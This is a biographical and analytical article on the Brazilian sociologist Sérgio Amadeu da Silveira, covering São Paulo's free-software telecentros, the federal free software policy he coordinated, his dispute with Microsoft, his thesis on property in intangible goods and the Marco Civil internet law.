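# Sérgio Amadeu da Silveira: from São Paulo's telecentros to the Federal University of ABC

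## Political science at the University of São Paulo and the city's telecentros, 1985–2003

Sérgio Amadeu da Silveira is a Brazilian sociologist, with a doctorate in political science, who studies the politics of software and the internet. According to his columnist profile at Latinoamérica21, *Sérgio Amadeu da Silveira*, he launched São Paulo's free public internet centres in 2001, headed a federal technology agency from 2003 to 2005 and is now an associate professor at the Federal University of ABC (UFABC), in the industrial region next to the city. Most of his public work is about who controls the programs and networks that other people depend on.

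### Free software and digital exclusion

Programmers write software as source code, text that people can read and that a computer translates into instructions it can run. Free software has open source code, and anyone may use, copy, change and redistribute it. Proprietary software comes under a licence that restricts its use, and its maker normally keeps the source code closed.

In his 2004 primer *Software livre*, Silveira explains the difference between free and proprietary software with a comparison from Richard Stallman, president of the Free Software Foundation. A program is like a cake recipe, since both are lists of instructions, and a proprietary program is a cake sold without the recipe. Silveira also writes that the buyer of a proprietary program is closer to a tenant than to a homeowner, who may knock down walls or sell the house, because the buyer has only paid for permission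 to use the program. "Free" refers to freedom, not price, though free software usually carries no licence fee. He adds that users may do anything with free software except make it proprietary. That is true of software under the GPL, the licence he favoured, but some other free licences allow proprietary versions.

Digital exclusion is treated as a form of social inequality. In a book he co-edited in 2003, Silveira defined it as the lack of a computer, internet access and the basic knowledge to use them. This was the normal condition in Brazil at the time. In 2001, when the national household survey first included a question about the internet, 12.6% of homes had a computer and 8.6% were online (Barros, 2003, *Brasil tenta tirar atraso na corrida da inclusão digital*).

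### From the university to city politics

Silveira took his degree in social sciences at the University of São Paulo between 1985 and 1989. He returned in 1998 for a master's in political science, completed in 2000 with the dissertation *Poder no ciberespaço* (Power in cyberspace), on the nation-state and the regulation and control of the internet. From August 1995, he taught political economy and new communication technologies to journalism students at Faculdade Cásper Líbero, a São Paulo college (Silveira 2010, *Curriculum Vitae*). He kept that part-time post until the end of 2002, through nearly all of his time at city hall.

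Silveira entered government through the Instituto Florestan Fernandes, a policy institute founded in October 1999. Its president, Marta Suplicy, was the Workers' Party candidate for mayor of São Paulo, and the institute drafted proposals for her programme. Silveira coordinated the institute's projects part-time from February to December 2000. That job led to Sampa.org, a pilot network of ten telecentros in and around Capão Redondo, a poor district on the edge of the city. Telecentros are public centres, usually in poor districts, that offer computers, free internet access and computer courses.

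Azevedo, in *Inclusão digital tem que ser política pública*, traces the pilot through interviews with the people who set it up. Until 2000 the most vigorous Brazilian effort of this kind was the Comitê para Democratização da Informática (CDI), an NGO whose computer schools depended on private donations and mostly had no internet connection. The Sampa.org group began instead by asking how citizens could use computers to keep watch on the state, and its discussion gradually shifted towards access. Silveira said his main contribution was to make the right to use the internet the central idea.

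The organisers wanted something working before the election, and one of them, Félix Sanchez, acknowledged that the election period had helped a great deal. Six centres opened on 13 July 2000 on the premises of community organisations, and four more followed two months later. Some residents saw them as a marketing exercise for computer companies, and others thought poverty should be tackled first. Silveira complained that people misunderstood the project, either wanting courses and jobs or putting up what he called shallow ideological resistance. His complaint looks weaker in hindsight, because much of the later municipal programme consisted of courses.

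The group also argued over whether to work with Microsoft. It evidently worked with the company for a while, since *Inclusão Digital no Brasil*, a doctoral thesis on the management of telecentros (Macadar, 2004), lists Sampa.org in its first phase among the projects that Microsoft supported. Silveira concluded from the experience that companies were useful for putting a coalition together but much less useful for funding the project afterwards. In December 2000 the project's technical committee gave Suplicy, by then mayor-elect, a paper on digital inclusion and electronic government.

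### How a telecentro worked

Suplicy's administration set up an electronic government office in 2001, and Silveira was its general coordinator from February of that year until January 2003. According to Macadar, the office had three tasks: to merge about 13 separate municipal websites into one portal, to spread free software through the administration, and to write and carry out a digital inclusion plan. The plan was needed because most residents would not have benefited from public services on the portal. João Cassino, who ran the portal, told Azevedo that only about 15% of the city's people had internet access.

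The office used the city's human development index to choose sites, giving priority to the lowest-ranked districts. Cidade Tiradentes, on the city's far eastern edge, ranked last in early 2001, and the first telecentro opened there that June in a disused block of shops belonging to the municipal housing company. Drug dealers had been using the building. Cassino said that the centre drew about 350 people a day and that the dealing moved elsewhere in the district. A community bakery and a health post followed.

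Anyone could register free of charge. A typical centre had 20 computers, and Barros found that 15 of them were for basic courses and workshops, which left five for people who only wanted to use the internet. The basic course lasted 20 hours and covered skills such as word processing and spreadsheets. Bottentuit Junior and Firmo (2004), in *Empresa, governo e sociedade*, quote a city rule for use outside the courses that barred only pornography and expressly allowed games, chat and typing CVs.

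Each centre also had a management council of local people, but accounts of its power differ. Cassino said that the councils set opening hours and time limits, and Selaimen, in *El Proyecto de Telecentros de São Paulo*, wrote that they were in charge of priorities and activities. Barros, who interviewed the city's community liaison officer, reported that they made no decisions and only pointed out faults and carried messages to city hall. Barros's account is safer to accept, since Cassino and Selaimen both belonged to organisations that ran the programme. The councils may still have helped with security. Thieves robbed four centres during installation, but by August 2003, according to Cassino, none had been robbed after opening.

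The first machines could run either of two operating systems, one of which was GNU/Linux, the best-known free system. Beatriz Tibiriçá, who succeeded Silveira as coordinator, told Linux Magazine in late 2004 that the city had offered to keep both if Microsoft donated an equipped centre, but the company never replied. In practice, users used only the free system. The city built its own version of GNU/Linux, called Sacix, and by early 2004 all the centres ran GNU/Linux with the Mozilla browser and the OpenOffice suite.

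The city saved on licences because free software has no fee for each copy. It saved on hardware by using one ordinary computer as a server, which stored the files and ran the programs. The other machines only displayed the results, so they needed no hard disk and very little memory, and each cost about US$250. Maintenance was also cheaper because technicians could look after the server remotely. Tibiriçá told Pereira Filho (2005), in *Inclusão digital aposta cada vez mais na força do software livre*, that she managed 124 servers instead of more than 2,000 computers, and that this would have been impossible with proprietary software. The second claim is overstated, because Microsoft had sold software for running terminals from a server since the late 1990s, although it charged for the licences.

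The city's savings are much less clear. Barros cites a municipal estimate of R$2.5 million in licences for 2002. In 2004 Tibiriçá gave a figure of R$15 million for equipment, maintenance and licences together, while Pereira Filho gives R$21 million a year for licence fees alone. The last figure is hard to believe because it is nearly seven times the price of the hardware. Cassino put the price of a centre's 20 computers at R$25,000, which makes about R$3.1 million for all 124 centres.

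The main expense was running the centres, rather than licences or machines. Cassino estimated that a centre cost R$100,000 a year to run, including staff, which was four times the price of its computers.

### The case for public policy

Those running costs are a large part of why Silveira wanted the state to pay. Cassino said that companies would donate computers but would rarely commit to keeping a centre open. Silveira set out his position in a 50-page book in 2001, *Exclusão digital: a miséria na era da informação* (Digital exclusion: destitution in the information age). *Exclusão digital: um problema social, tecnológico ou econômico?*, an article in a journal of the Catholic University of São Paulo, summarises the book's thesis that being cut off from the technology is itself a form of destitution, and that government should therefore make digital inclusion and technological literacy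 public policy.

He gave his reasons in an interview the same year, which Azevedo quotes. He argued that donations and volunteers could not reach a whole population. Only the state had ever extended schooling to everyone, and he said it should provide internet access in the same way, as a right. It would also have to pay for upkeep, since delivering a computer was not enough. Bottentuit Junior and Firmo make the same comparison at more length. They argue that the market will not include people who have no money, just as literacy would not have become general if schooling had not become free and public. They add that a country needs to act quickly to have enough trained people in time to take advantage of opportunities for development.

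The French philosopher Pierre Lévy objected that Brazil's problem was illiteracy and a lack of cultural resources, not a shortage of computers. This is a good objection to schemes that only hand out equipment. The telecentros also taught, although a 20-hour course in office programs does little for someone who reads badly. Other opponents accepted the centres but wanted users to pay, perhaps one real a visit. Cassino answered that one real was a lot of money in those districts and that any charge would shut out the people the centres were for.

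Silveira took the slogan "digital inclusion has to be public policy" to the first national workshop on the subject, in Brasília in 2001. Azevedo notes that the term "public policy" appeared once in that workshop's final report but five times in the charter of the 2007 workshop, which was organised around the idea. Word counts are weak evidence of influence. Between the two workshops, many of the organisers of Sampa.org and the telecentros had also moved into the federal government, which probably did more for the idea than the book.

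In 2003 Silveira and Cassino edited *Software livre e inclusão digital* (Free software and digital inclusion), a 340-page collection that joined the two causes. Silveira's chapter linked them to what he called counter-hegemonic globalisation. Marcos Mazoni's chapter described the early use of free software in the state of Rio Grande do Sul.

### The numbers, and whose they were

The network grew slowly at first and then very fast.

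| Date | Centres | People | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 5 | | Azevedo |
| 2002 | 20 | | Azevedo |
| May 2003 | 47 | about 95,000 registered | Barros |
| August 2003 | 63 | | Azevedo |
| Early 2004 | 106 | 300,000 | Silveira, quoting Tibiriçá |
| End of 2004 | 124 | 535,000 over four years | Pereira Filho |
| End of 2004 | 128 | half a million a month | Selaimen |

The numbers of centres in the last two rows differ slightly, perhaps because six more were about to open when Tibiriçá counted 124. The figures for people look very different because they count different things. Selaimen's half a million a month only makes sense as visits, roughly 150 a day for each centre, while the 535,000 are individuals.

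Silveira left in January 2003 to head the federal agency ITI. By Cassino's count, there were about 20 centres then, one in six of the eventual total. Some of the 27 or so that opened by May must have been in preparation under him. The original plan, from January 2001, was for 50. The concept, the free software and the first centres date from his time. Most of the growth came during Tibiriçá's two years in charge, so the large figures usually associated with him mainly reflect her tenure.

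Much of the daily work fell to RITS, an NGO that supports other civil society organisations with technology and had advised Sampa.org from the start. The city paid for the municipal programme's equipment, furniture, maintenance and connections, while RITS managed and trained telecentro staff and ran the system for registering users. Macadar describes a typical team as three or four city employees, one technician hired through RITS and up to three student interns, usually with some volunteers from the neighbourhood.

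### What users gained

The fullest evaluation is a 2004 survey by RITS, which helped to run the project it was assessing. Selaimen, RITS's communications coordinator, summarises the results. About 70% of users were under 19 and fewer than 1% were over 60, while men outnumbered women by less than three percentage points. A quarter of respondents came every day. Almost everyone called the project relevant, though people tend to say this about a free service, and 63% called it very important to the community. When RITS asked what else the centres should offer, 53% wanted courses, mostly in computing and the internet. Respondents most often completed the sentence "For me, the telecentro is the place where I can…" with "learn".

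That falls short of the political hopes of 2000, and Selaimen concedes that the centres would need something more before people saw them as places for social and political participation. Among the exceptions were users in Cidade Tiradentes, who met at their telecentro and founded an environmental group.

More than 105,000 people had completed the basic course by late 2004. Pereira Filho tells of Vanessa Pereira, a 27-year-old with a paralysed leg, who took the course in ten days because a telemarketing firm had made it a condition of hiring her, and who got the job. He also tells of Catarine Fernandes, who learned to use a computer after failing the selection for a secretary's post and was still unemployed. Neither these stories nor the survey compares users with similar people who had no telecentro, so the effect on jobs or schooling is unknown. Silveira did not promise such an effect. He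 told Barros that digital inclusion does not solve social and economic problems, and that the point was the right to communicate, whether a person was rich or poor. The users may have seen it differently, since a 16-year-old monitor at one centre said that people mostly wanted to print their CVs.

The choice of software also drew criticism. Rodrigo Alvarez of the CDI argued that about 90% of companies needed staff who could use Microsoft products, so training poor people on anything else in a way excluded them again. Tibiriçá replied that the courses taught what a word processor or spreadsheet does rather than how to use one brand, and she cited a former student who coped well with the proprietary programs at his job. Carlos Seabra of the University of São Paulo, who favoured free software, thought both camps exaggerated. He said that using one kind of software or the other made nobody more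 or less of a citizen, and that putting GNU/Linux on an old machine in a favela was not digital inclusion.

Critics had also asked what would happen when the government changed. Cassino's answer in 2003 was to make the network too big to dismantle and to count on residents to fight for it. After the Workers' Party lost the city in the 2004 election, the centres stayed open, but Selaimen writes that they lost their free software and their form of governance, and that some lost city support for connections and maintenance. Free software came back later. In *Conectividade e Inclusão Digital na Prefeitura de São Paulo (2013-2016)*, Cassino (2016), who by then ran the programme, counted 150 telecentros serving 126,000 people a month, and all the centres used free or open-source programs.

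## The ITI and the federal free software policy, 2003–2005

Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of the Workers' Party took office as president in January 2003. His chief of staff, José Dirceu, offered Silveira the presidency of the Instituto Nacional de Tecnologia da Informação (ITI), an agency attached to Dirceu's office, and Silveira started in February.

The ITI's work was digital certification, which had little to do with free software. According to Milano's *A construção social do mercado colaborativo de software livre* (2016), the previous government had created it to manage the cryptography in the state's certification systems. A digital certificate ties a person or organisation to a cryptographic key, so that others can check who signed an electronic document. Certification authorities issue the certificates, and a root authority vouches for them. The ITI is the root authority of ICP-Brasil,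 the national system, so anyone checking an official signature follows a chain of certificates that ends with the ITI's own.

Silveira had no training in cryptography and only two years' experience in public administration. Marcelo Branco, a free software organiser from Rio Grande do Sul, recalled Silveira saying in early 2003 that he did not know exactly what the ITI was but was going there to implement free software. According to Milano, Silveira then told Lula and Dirceu that if they backed him on this, he would make sure the ITI worked.

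Dirceu backed Silveira and set up a federal committee for implementing free software, which first met in mid-2003. Silveira became its coordinator, a job that made him widely known. He also sat on the board of Serpro, the federal data-processing company, and on CGI.br, the committee that steers the internet in Brazil.

### Preference without compulsion

In May 2003 Dirceu announced that the federal government would give preference to free software. On 2 October the committee approved 18 guidelines and 29 actions. Federal bodies were to stop adding to their proprietary systems where they could, replace the existing ones gradually and buy hardware that worked with free systems. They were also to let citizens use public services without owning a particular brand of software. This last requirement changed the government's programs for filing income tax returns, which ran only on Windows until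 2003 and on several systems by mid-2004.

Much of the action list amounted to lobbying inside the government. The committee planned to recruit opinion-formers among senior officials, put free software on the agenda of their meetings, train support staff and draft tender conditions that favoured free software. It had no power to compel ministries. Josh Lerner and Kerry Herman (2005), in *Software Livre: Brazil and Open Source*, mention a goal of having at least 80% of the computers the government bought in 2004 run open-source software, but the guidelines containing it were not binding. Silveira presented this as a virtue, saying in an interview for Cadina's *Microsoft: "Drug-Dealing Methods"* that the government had issued no decrees or prohibitions and had only held meetings to show ministries that free software was better, so those that switched did so because they wanted to.

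He may have had little choice. A bill to give free software preference in public bodies had stalled in Congress, and Milano records that attempts to make its use compulsory also failed. Luiz Fernando Furlan, the minister for industry and trade, openly opposed the policy. He thought it strange to discriminate against proprietary software when so many small and medium Brazilian firms were developing software.

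By April 2005, some of Silveira's colleagues wanted to go beyond persuasion. Renato Martini, one of his senior officials, said in Bloomberg's *Brazil Extends Microsoft Challenge With Global Group* that Dirceu was studying a decree that would make open-source software the standard and allow proprietary software only in exceptional cases. Lula does not appear to have signed it.

### Five arguments for free software

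In March 2004, while Silveira was in office, the Workers' Party's foundation published his primer *Software livre*, whose subtitle means "the fight for the freedom of knowledge". It is a campaigning book, and one chapter gives five arguments for Brazil to adopt free software.

The macroeconomic argument is that Brazil sends licence fees abroad as royalties and could computerise its schools, firms and public offices more cheaply without them. Emilio Umeoka, Microsoft's president in Brazil, answered that free software was no basis for an export industry, because "there's no revenue from something free". Silveira told Cadina that most of the world's IT firms no longer depended on licence fees, and that Brazil's largest IT firm made less than 20% of its earnings from them. He expected Brazilian companies to sell development and support abroad.

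On security, Silveira argues that a government can inspect all the code of a free program and remove any routine it distrusts, but cannot be sure that a proprietary program has no back door or does not send information to another government. He notes that even Microsoft had started to show its code to governments, but he considers such inspections a poor substitute because companies often charged for them or demanded confidentiality agreements that exposed the inspector to a lawsuit. This is a sound argument for access to source code, though the government would still have had to train and pay people to inspect it.

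The argument from technological autonomy is that Brazilians who can read and change a program learn to develop technology instead of only consuming it. Silveira's example is Marcelo Tosatti, who at 19 took charge of maintaining version 2.4 of the Linux kernel, the core of the GNU/Linux operating system. But becoming independent of Microsoft partly meant accepting help from another American company, IBM, which gave equipment, US$1 million and five of the 14 staff for a free software training centre at the University of Brasília. The ITI helped to set up the centre, which trained almost 800 teachers and technical staff in its first four months. Unlike Microsoft, IBM did not own the software it was promoting, and this difference mattered to Silveira. But IBM had its own reasons to help, and called Brazil its hottest growth market in the Americas.

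Supplier independence depends on contracts. If the government commissions a program, receives the source code and publishes it under a free licence, it can hire a different company to improve it later. Lerner and Herman describe a private customer with similar reasoning who asked Certisign, a Brazilian online security company, for open code, partly to be able to audit it and perhaps also in case Certisign disappeared. Two years later, the customer had not changed a line and was still paying Certisign for improvements. The right to switch may have given the customer bargaining power, but it still relied on one supplier.

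The fifth argument is about democracy. Silveira compares basic software and network protocols to languages, which no company should own. He also borrows the American law professor Lawrence Lessig's idea that software works like law, since it permits some actions and blocks others, though users see the limits as merely technical. He concludes that decisions about what software allows should be shared and democratic. Free software opens these decisions to inspection, but it is less clear that it makes them democratic, since people who cannot program have little say in either free or proprietary software.

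Brazil made similar arguments at the United Nations summit on the information society in Geneva in December 2003, with Silveira in the delegation. Marília Sardenberg, a Brazilian representative, said that the Americans had wanted either to leave free software out or to insert a principle of technological neutrality. She considered it a first victory that the subject was discussed at all.

### What 3 million licences would cost

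Silveira illustrated the macroeconomic argument with the example of schools. If Brazil put 30 computers in each of its 100,000 main public schools, it would need licences for an operating system and office programs on 3 million computers. At US$100 per computer, the licences would cost US$300 million, and he expected the country to pay that about every two years.

The multiplication is correct, but the result depends heavily on the assumed price and how often licences are renewed. The US$100 price was meant to be low. Officials in Extremadura, a poor region of Spain that had put its own version of GNU/Linux in its schools, reckoned that licences for their 66,000 computers would have cost €66 million, or €1,000 each. But organisations did not always renew every two years. Brazil's national statistics agency told Bloomberg in 2005 that it had not upgraded any of its Microsoft software since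 2000 because of the cost.

The bigger problem is that the sum leaves out costs other than licences. At a public IT congress in June 2004, Microsoft's national technology director, Nabuco Barcelos, said that licences made up only 4% of the total value of a solution. On that figure, computerising the schools would cost US$7.5 billion with licences and US$7.2 billion without them. Microsoft also maintained that its products were cheaper than Linux once customers counted staff training, system management and the extra programs they would need.

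Barcelos's 4% looks too low for the federal government. The ITI estimated that the government spent R$300 million a year on licences out of R$2.8 billion on information technology, or nearly 11%. Still, almost nine-tenths of the spending went to other things, some of which a migration makes more expensive, at least at first.

Schools were a good example for Silveira to choose, because only 19% of Brazil's public schools had computers in 2004. A school without computers has no old files to convert, and its teachers need training whichever system it buys. A ministry with thousands of Windows machines has to convert documents, replace programs and retrain people who already know how to do their jobs.

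Silveira accepted that migration had an initial cost. In 2005 he told Lerner and Herman that his greatest challenge was convincing the government's economic officials to invest in a migration plan at a time of austerity. He still expected very large savings in the medium term.

### The "drug dealer" dispute

The US$300 million saving would also disappear if Microsoft gave schools its software for free, as it sometimes did. Silveira thought such gifts were a trap. He told Cadina that public money would be spent teaching children to use one company's products. In small towns where only the school had computers, the chemist's and the bakery would then have to use the same products and pay for them.

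His book reprints an article by the engineer Rubens Queiroz de Almeida that gives an example from Namibia. SchoolNet, an NGO, was offered free copies of Microsoft Office for 50 donated laptops but would have had to buy the operating system for US$9,000. Meeting all the conditions would have cost SchoolNet US$31,000 for a gift worth US$2,000, and it declined.

In the 17 March 2004 issue of the news magazine Carta Capital, Silveira compared Microsoft's offers of Windows to state and city governments to the practice of a drug dealer. Microsoft's Brazilian subsidiary responded on 7 June with a filing in the criminal court of São Paulo. In the filing, which Cassidy quotes at length in *Microsoft sues Brazilian magazine, IT official for defamation*, the company called his statements "absurd and criminal" and asked whether he had used the drug dealer phrase. It also asked what he meant by a "strategy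 of fear, uncertainty and doubt", a stock expression in the computer industry for scaring customers away from rival products. According to IT World Canada, the company also wanted him to pay for a retraction in the magazine.

Microsoft's filing was a demand for an explanation under the Press Law, which dated from the military dictatorship. Such a demand was the first step towards suing for defamation, but Microsoft never went further. Many reports wrongly called it a lawsuit, among them Cassidy's and The Register's *Microsoft sues over South American drug allegations*, and Milano repeated the mistake in 2016. Cadina dates the article to 30 March and the demand to 14 May, but the filing is the better authority. Its date for the article fits the three-month limit for suing, which the ITI's lawyers said had run out on 17 June.

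Silveira refused to answer. He said publicly that the demand was too improper to deserve a reply and that the government owed monopolies no explanations. He also refused because lawyers had told him that any answer from him would count as an answer from the government. A petition supporting him had more than 8,000 signatures by 27 June, and his backers included Lessig and Richard Stallman. Robert Scoble, a Microsoft developer, wrote on his blog that using lawyers to silence critics was a major mistake.

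Microsoft backed down, saying it was "not suing anyone". On 18 June, the day after the deadline, it issued a statement accepting Brazil's right to choose the best technology for its needs.

*A legal attack in Brazil* (2004), published by the Linux news site LWN, judged both the remark and Microsoft's reaction excessive. That seems fair. Silveira's point that free copies create paying customers later was serious, and Bill Gates had made much the same point in 1998 when he said of people who copied Microsoft's software, "They'll get sort of addicted". But Silveira was a public official responsible for technology policy, and comparing a supplier to a criminal made it easier for opponents to call the policy ideological. In the short run, the dispute clearly helped him, and Milano concludes that it strengthened the free software movement.

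### Savings and migrations

The policy saved some money. Agência Brasil reported that 15 federal ministries and agencies avoided R$28.5 million in licence payments between October 2003 and September 2004. That was nearly a tenth of the federal government's annual spending on licences and about 1% of its annual spending on information technology. The figure doesn't subtract the cost of training or support. Lerner and Herman cite a government projection of US$56 million in spending to adopt Linux by 2005. At about US$10 million a year, the savings would have taken more than five years to cover that amount unless they grew.

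The committee grew from 43 federal bodies in 2003 to 58 by mid-2004 and 91 in 2005, faster than the savings grew. Joining was voluntary and did not commit a body to much migration.

In June 2004 Silveira said that the government had moved 4,000 to 5,000 of its 300,000 computers, less than 2%, to open-source software, and that he believed half could be running it in three years. He was more careful with Cadina, saying it was hard to be precise without a precedent. He was optimistic because he expected adoption to spread. If several ministries, the government's servers and the schools had switched by the end of Lula's term, small firms buying their first computers would follow, because people tend to choose what others around them already use. São Paulo's telecentros had shown that ordinary users could use free software on desktops.

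The chain reaction did not happen, at least not on that scale. Milano lists many migrations, including servers and databases at the social security data company Dataprev, systems at Serpro and the Ministry of Culture, and software for the army. But these look like separate decisions. Banco do Brasil, the largest bank in Latin America, moved to free software for stability, security and flexibility, without help from the activists around Silveira. The statistics agency, which had a third of its 4,500 desktops on free software by 2005, said it simply wanted to save money.

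Desktops were the hardest computers to move to free software. The federal district's court moved all 16 of its database servers to Linux in 2004, but its workstations ran proprietary software, and it was only preparing a pilot in one municipality for 2005. About 93% of all desktops in Brazil ran Windows that year. In 2005 the government tried to reach home users with PC Conectado, which subsidised computers running free software. Buyers could pay slightly more for a machine with Microsoft's programs, and some free software advocates conceded that users would eventually need those programs anyway.

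Nobody seems to have published a final count of how many of the 300,000 federal computers moved to free software. In 2007 a writer for Linux.com found signs of progress in Brazil hard to see. Brazzil's *How the Free Software Movement Is Winning the War in Brazil* (2008) disputed this, though its writers ran an open-source company. They interviewed Marcos Mazoni, by then head of Serpro, who described a slow process that met plenty of resistance, some of it from specialists who feared their skills would lose value. He said the government would not migrate anything that was not ready, a much more modest aim than migrating half of all computers in three years.

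### Departure and the committee after 2005

Silveira left the ITI in the second half of 2005, but there is no reliable account of why. On 12 September, a supporter, mvdiogo (2005), wrote to an international mailing list in *Please help Brazilian free Software Project* that Silveira was leaving because a political decision had cut off funds for his projects. The message asked readers to sign a petition to keep him, so it is weak evidence, although it fits Silveira's complaints about money.

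He had other frustrations. He told Lerner and Herman that pressure from some multinationals had "paralyzed us", and that a major proprietary software company had hired the head of Serpro, who knew the government's plans. He may also never have meant to stay. Martini, his successor at the ITI, recalled him saying on arrival that he was a teacher who had come to stir things up and then go home.

The committee continued under Martini. Mazoni took over in April 2008, and Dalmazo (2008) reports in *Comitê de software livre ganha perfil executor na nova gestão* that the committee's main task changed from supporting regulation to helping federal bodies carry out migrations. That month the Planning Ministry took over the government's free software website from the ITI. In January 2011 the ministry issued a rule that Silveira (2011) welcomed as consolidating free software in government.

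By then the ITI no longer led the policy. In the *Relatório de Gestão 2025*, the ITI's president describes the year's work as digital certification, civil identification and the security of electronic transactions, which is close to the job Silveira was appointed to do.

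## Doctorate, internet rights and the move to UFABC, 2005–2020

Silveira left the ITI in September 2005, according to his CV, and completed his doctorate in political science at the University of São Paulo the same year. He had begun it in 2001, when the first telecentros opened, so he did most of the work while holding full-time government posts. Cláudio Vouga, who had also supervised his master's dissertation, supervised the thesis, *A Mobilização Colaborativa e a Teoria da Propriedade do Bem Intangível* (Collaborative mobilisation and the theory of property in intangible goods).

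### Property in goods that anyone can copy

In his 2004 primer, Silveira had argued that Brazil should adopt free software. In his thesis, he takes up the more general question of whether the usual justifications of property still work when the property is a program or an idea. He published an excerpt from the thesis as a long chapter, *Mobilização colaborativa, cultura hacker e a teoria da propriedade imaterial* (2009).

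Most theories of property start from scarcity. Two people cannot eat the same loaf, so a society needs rules about whose it is. Economists call such goods rival. Software is non-rival, because one person's use takes nothing from anyone else's. Imre Simon and Miguel Said Vieira give the example of a book with 5,000 copies, whose readers can all use its content at once.

Silveira applies this difference to the theory of John Locke, the 17th-century English philosopher who held that people come to own things by working on them. Locke added that nobody should take more than they could use before it spoiled. That limit does not apply to ideas, which do not spoil or run out, but Silveira finds another reason to restrict their ownership. Land comes from nature, whereas ideas come from culture, and people build new ideas largely out of other people's. He concludes that an idea need not have an owner,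 even though it always has an author.

He also argues that people could possess land or goods before states existed, but that the state invented property in information. Anyone who has seen a piece of information can repeat it, so its owner depends on the law to stop them. The difference is one of degree, since landowners also rely on courts and police.

Defenders of copyright and patents usually accept that copying is cheap. They argue that developing a program costs a lot and few firms would pay for it if competitors could copy the result, so the state grants a temporary monopoly. Silveira replies that monopolists produce less than society needs and may delay a new product to earn more from the last one. They also make later inventions more expensive, because new information is made mainly from existing information. His chief example is Microsoft, which charged computer makers for its DOS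 operating system on every machine they built, whether or not they installed it. A maker who chose a rival system therefore paid for both. This is good evidence that a dominant firm can abuse its position, but it doesn't show that people would write enough programs without copyright.

His evidence on that point is Debian, a volunteer community that develops a version of GNU/Linux. New developers must accept its social contract, which commits the project to keeping the system entirely free and not hiding its faults. Every year the developers debate on mailing lists and then elect a leader. They use the Condorcet method, in which voters rank the candidates and the winner is the one who would beat each of the others in a two-way contest. The leader speaks for the project and appoints a technical committee to settle disputes. Developers gain standing by solving other people's problems, and Silveira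 writes that knowing a lot counts for little without the desire to help.

He borrows the term "anti-rival" for software like this, which gains value as more people use it because some of them report faults or improve the code. Each developer contributes a little work and gets a whole system in return.

Debian shows that people can build and maintain something very complicated without exclusive ownership. It doesn't show how often this works, and Silveira himself notes that thousands of free projects never attract more than two or three developers. Programmers' time is still scarce, even if copies are abundant. Programmers can also use what they write and sell support for it, but these benefits would not pay for something like a drug trial. Free software still depends partly on property law, since the GPL relies on copyright to stop anyone from closing the code.

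Liberals in the tradition of Friedrich Hayek had warned that redistributing property would destroy freedom. Silveira concludes his thesis by arguing that people can gain ideas without others losing anything, so the freedom to share them is itself a form of redistribution. He thinks this is why free-market radicals and socialists could support the same movement. He found no class basis for that support, but did find that developers came mostly from the middle classes. That is a problem for his claim about redistribution, because free code most benefits people with the education and spare time to work on it.

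### From Cásper Líbero to UFABC

Silveira returned to Cásper Líbero in 2005 to teach a few hours a week on a postgraduate course. From 2006 to 2009 he had a full-time post there and supervised master's dissertations on subjects such as digital television, news aggregators and free music sites. From June 2009 to January 2010 he also worked six hours a week as content curator for Campus Party, a technology festival where participants camp on site with their computers.

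UFABC hired him in 2010 as a full-time *professor adjunto*, roughly an assistant professor. By April 2020 he was an associate professor with a research productivity fellowship from CNPq, the federal research council. *Colonialismo tecnológico ou como podemos resistir ao novo eugenismo digital* (Padilha and Facioli, 2020), an interview with him, mentions the associate professorship and the fellowship but gives no date for either.

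The books he edited in these years extended the free software model to other resources. He used the word "commons" for this, and in *O conceito de commons na cibercultura* (2008) he took its definition from the American legal scholar Yochai Benkler. A commons is a way of governing a resource in which no single person has exclusive control over its use. Silveira's 2007 collection on digital communication applied the idea to open spectrum, meaning radio frequencies that anyone may use without an exclusive licence. *Além das redes de colaboração* (Pretto and Silveira, 2008) brought together essays on education, film-making and intellectual property. In 2009 Silveira and Irineu Franco Perpetuo edited a book on the future of music after the CD, and in 2010 CGI.br published his collection on citizenship and digital networks.

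In January 2011 this interest brought him into conflict with the new culture minister, Ana de Hollanda, who had removed the Creative Commons licence from her ministry's website. Creative Commons licences let authors permit copying in advance, on conditions they choose. The ministry had promoted them under an earlier minister, the musician Gilberto Gil. Lawyers for ECAD, the office that collects music royalties in Brazil, said defending the licences meant defending big international corporations. The conductor Marco Venicio Andrade praised the new president, Dilma Rousseff, for restoring national sovereignty over cultural policy.

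Silveira (2011) answered that the big corporations were on the other side. The International Intellectual Property Alliance, an American industry group, had attacked Brazil in a February 2010 report for using more flexible licences and asked the US government to retaliate. He added that Brazilian diplomats had long fought for looser intellectual property agreements, and that the president's blog still carried a Creative Commons licence. The report is strong evidence of the entertainment industry's position, but weaker evidence of the position of technology companies, some of which profit when people share content freely.

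He also complained that free software and free culture activists had voted for Rousseff because of her promises, and that Hollanda was out of step with her own government. Hollanda stayed until September 2012, when Marta Suplicy replaced her. Silveira had started the telecentros under Suplicy when she was mayor.

### The Azeredo bill and the Marco Civil

The longest fight of these years was over internet law. In July 2008 the Senate passed Senator Eduardo Azeredo's cybercrime bill, which defined new computer crimes and would have made access providers keep connection records for three years. Opponents feared it would criminalise everyday online behaviour.

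Silveira was already arguing against such measures. In October 2007 he told IHU On-Line (2007), without naming Azeredo, that Brazilian bills to end anonymity on the internet would create a society of absolute control, stop people from having more than one identity online and help big research groups follow their digital traces. In 2008, according to his CV, he published an article on cybercrime with Oona Castro and Pablo Ortellado in a law magazine, and pieces titled "Internet sob ataque" (Internet under attack) in two other magazines.

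Most of his account of the later campaign comes from an interview he gave Padilha and Facioli six years after it ended. He said civil society answered Azeredo with the Marco Civil, a law that would begin with users' rights and duties instead of crimes. The government opened a draft to public consultation on a Ministry of Culture platform built with free software. Two rounds drew more than 2,000 contributions, which the Ministry of Justice worked into a bill, and Rousseff's government sent it to Congress.

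The main dispute there was over net neutrality, the rule that whoever controls the cables must treat all traffic alike. Silveira explained that telecoms companies could still charge more for a faster connection, but a customer who had bought 20 megabits per second could use them for email or video as they liked. The companies wanted to sell access more like cable television, with a basic price for email and the web and a higher one for sound and video. Their supporters said neutrality made everyone else pay for gamers, which Silveira called a fallacy. He dismissed this too quickly, because heavy users do impose costs on a shared network. But a company can recover those costs by charging for speed or volume, without deciding which applications people may use.

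In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, began to disclose the agency's mass surveillance, whose targets included Rousseff. Silveira said that the government had given the bill little importance until then, and that the communications minister had been very receptive to the telecoms companies. In his view, the law could not have passed without the disclosures, because surveillance agencies, banks, the copyright industry and the telecoms companies opposed it. The timing supports this view, since Rousseff signed the law in April 2014 after years of delay. The disclosures helped the law politically, but its neutrality rule does nothing to stop surveillance by a foreign intelligence agency.

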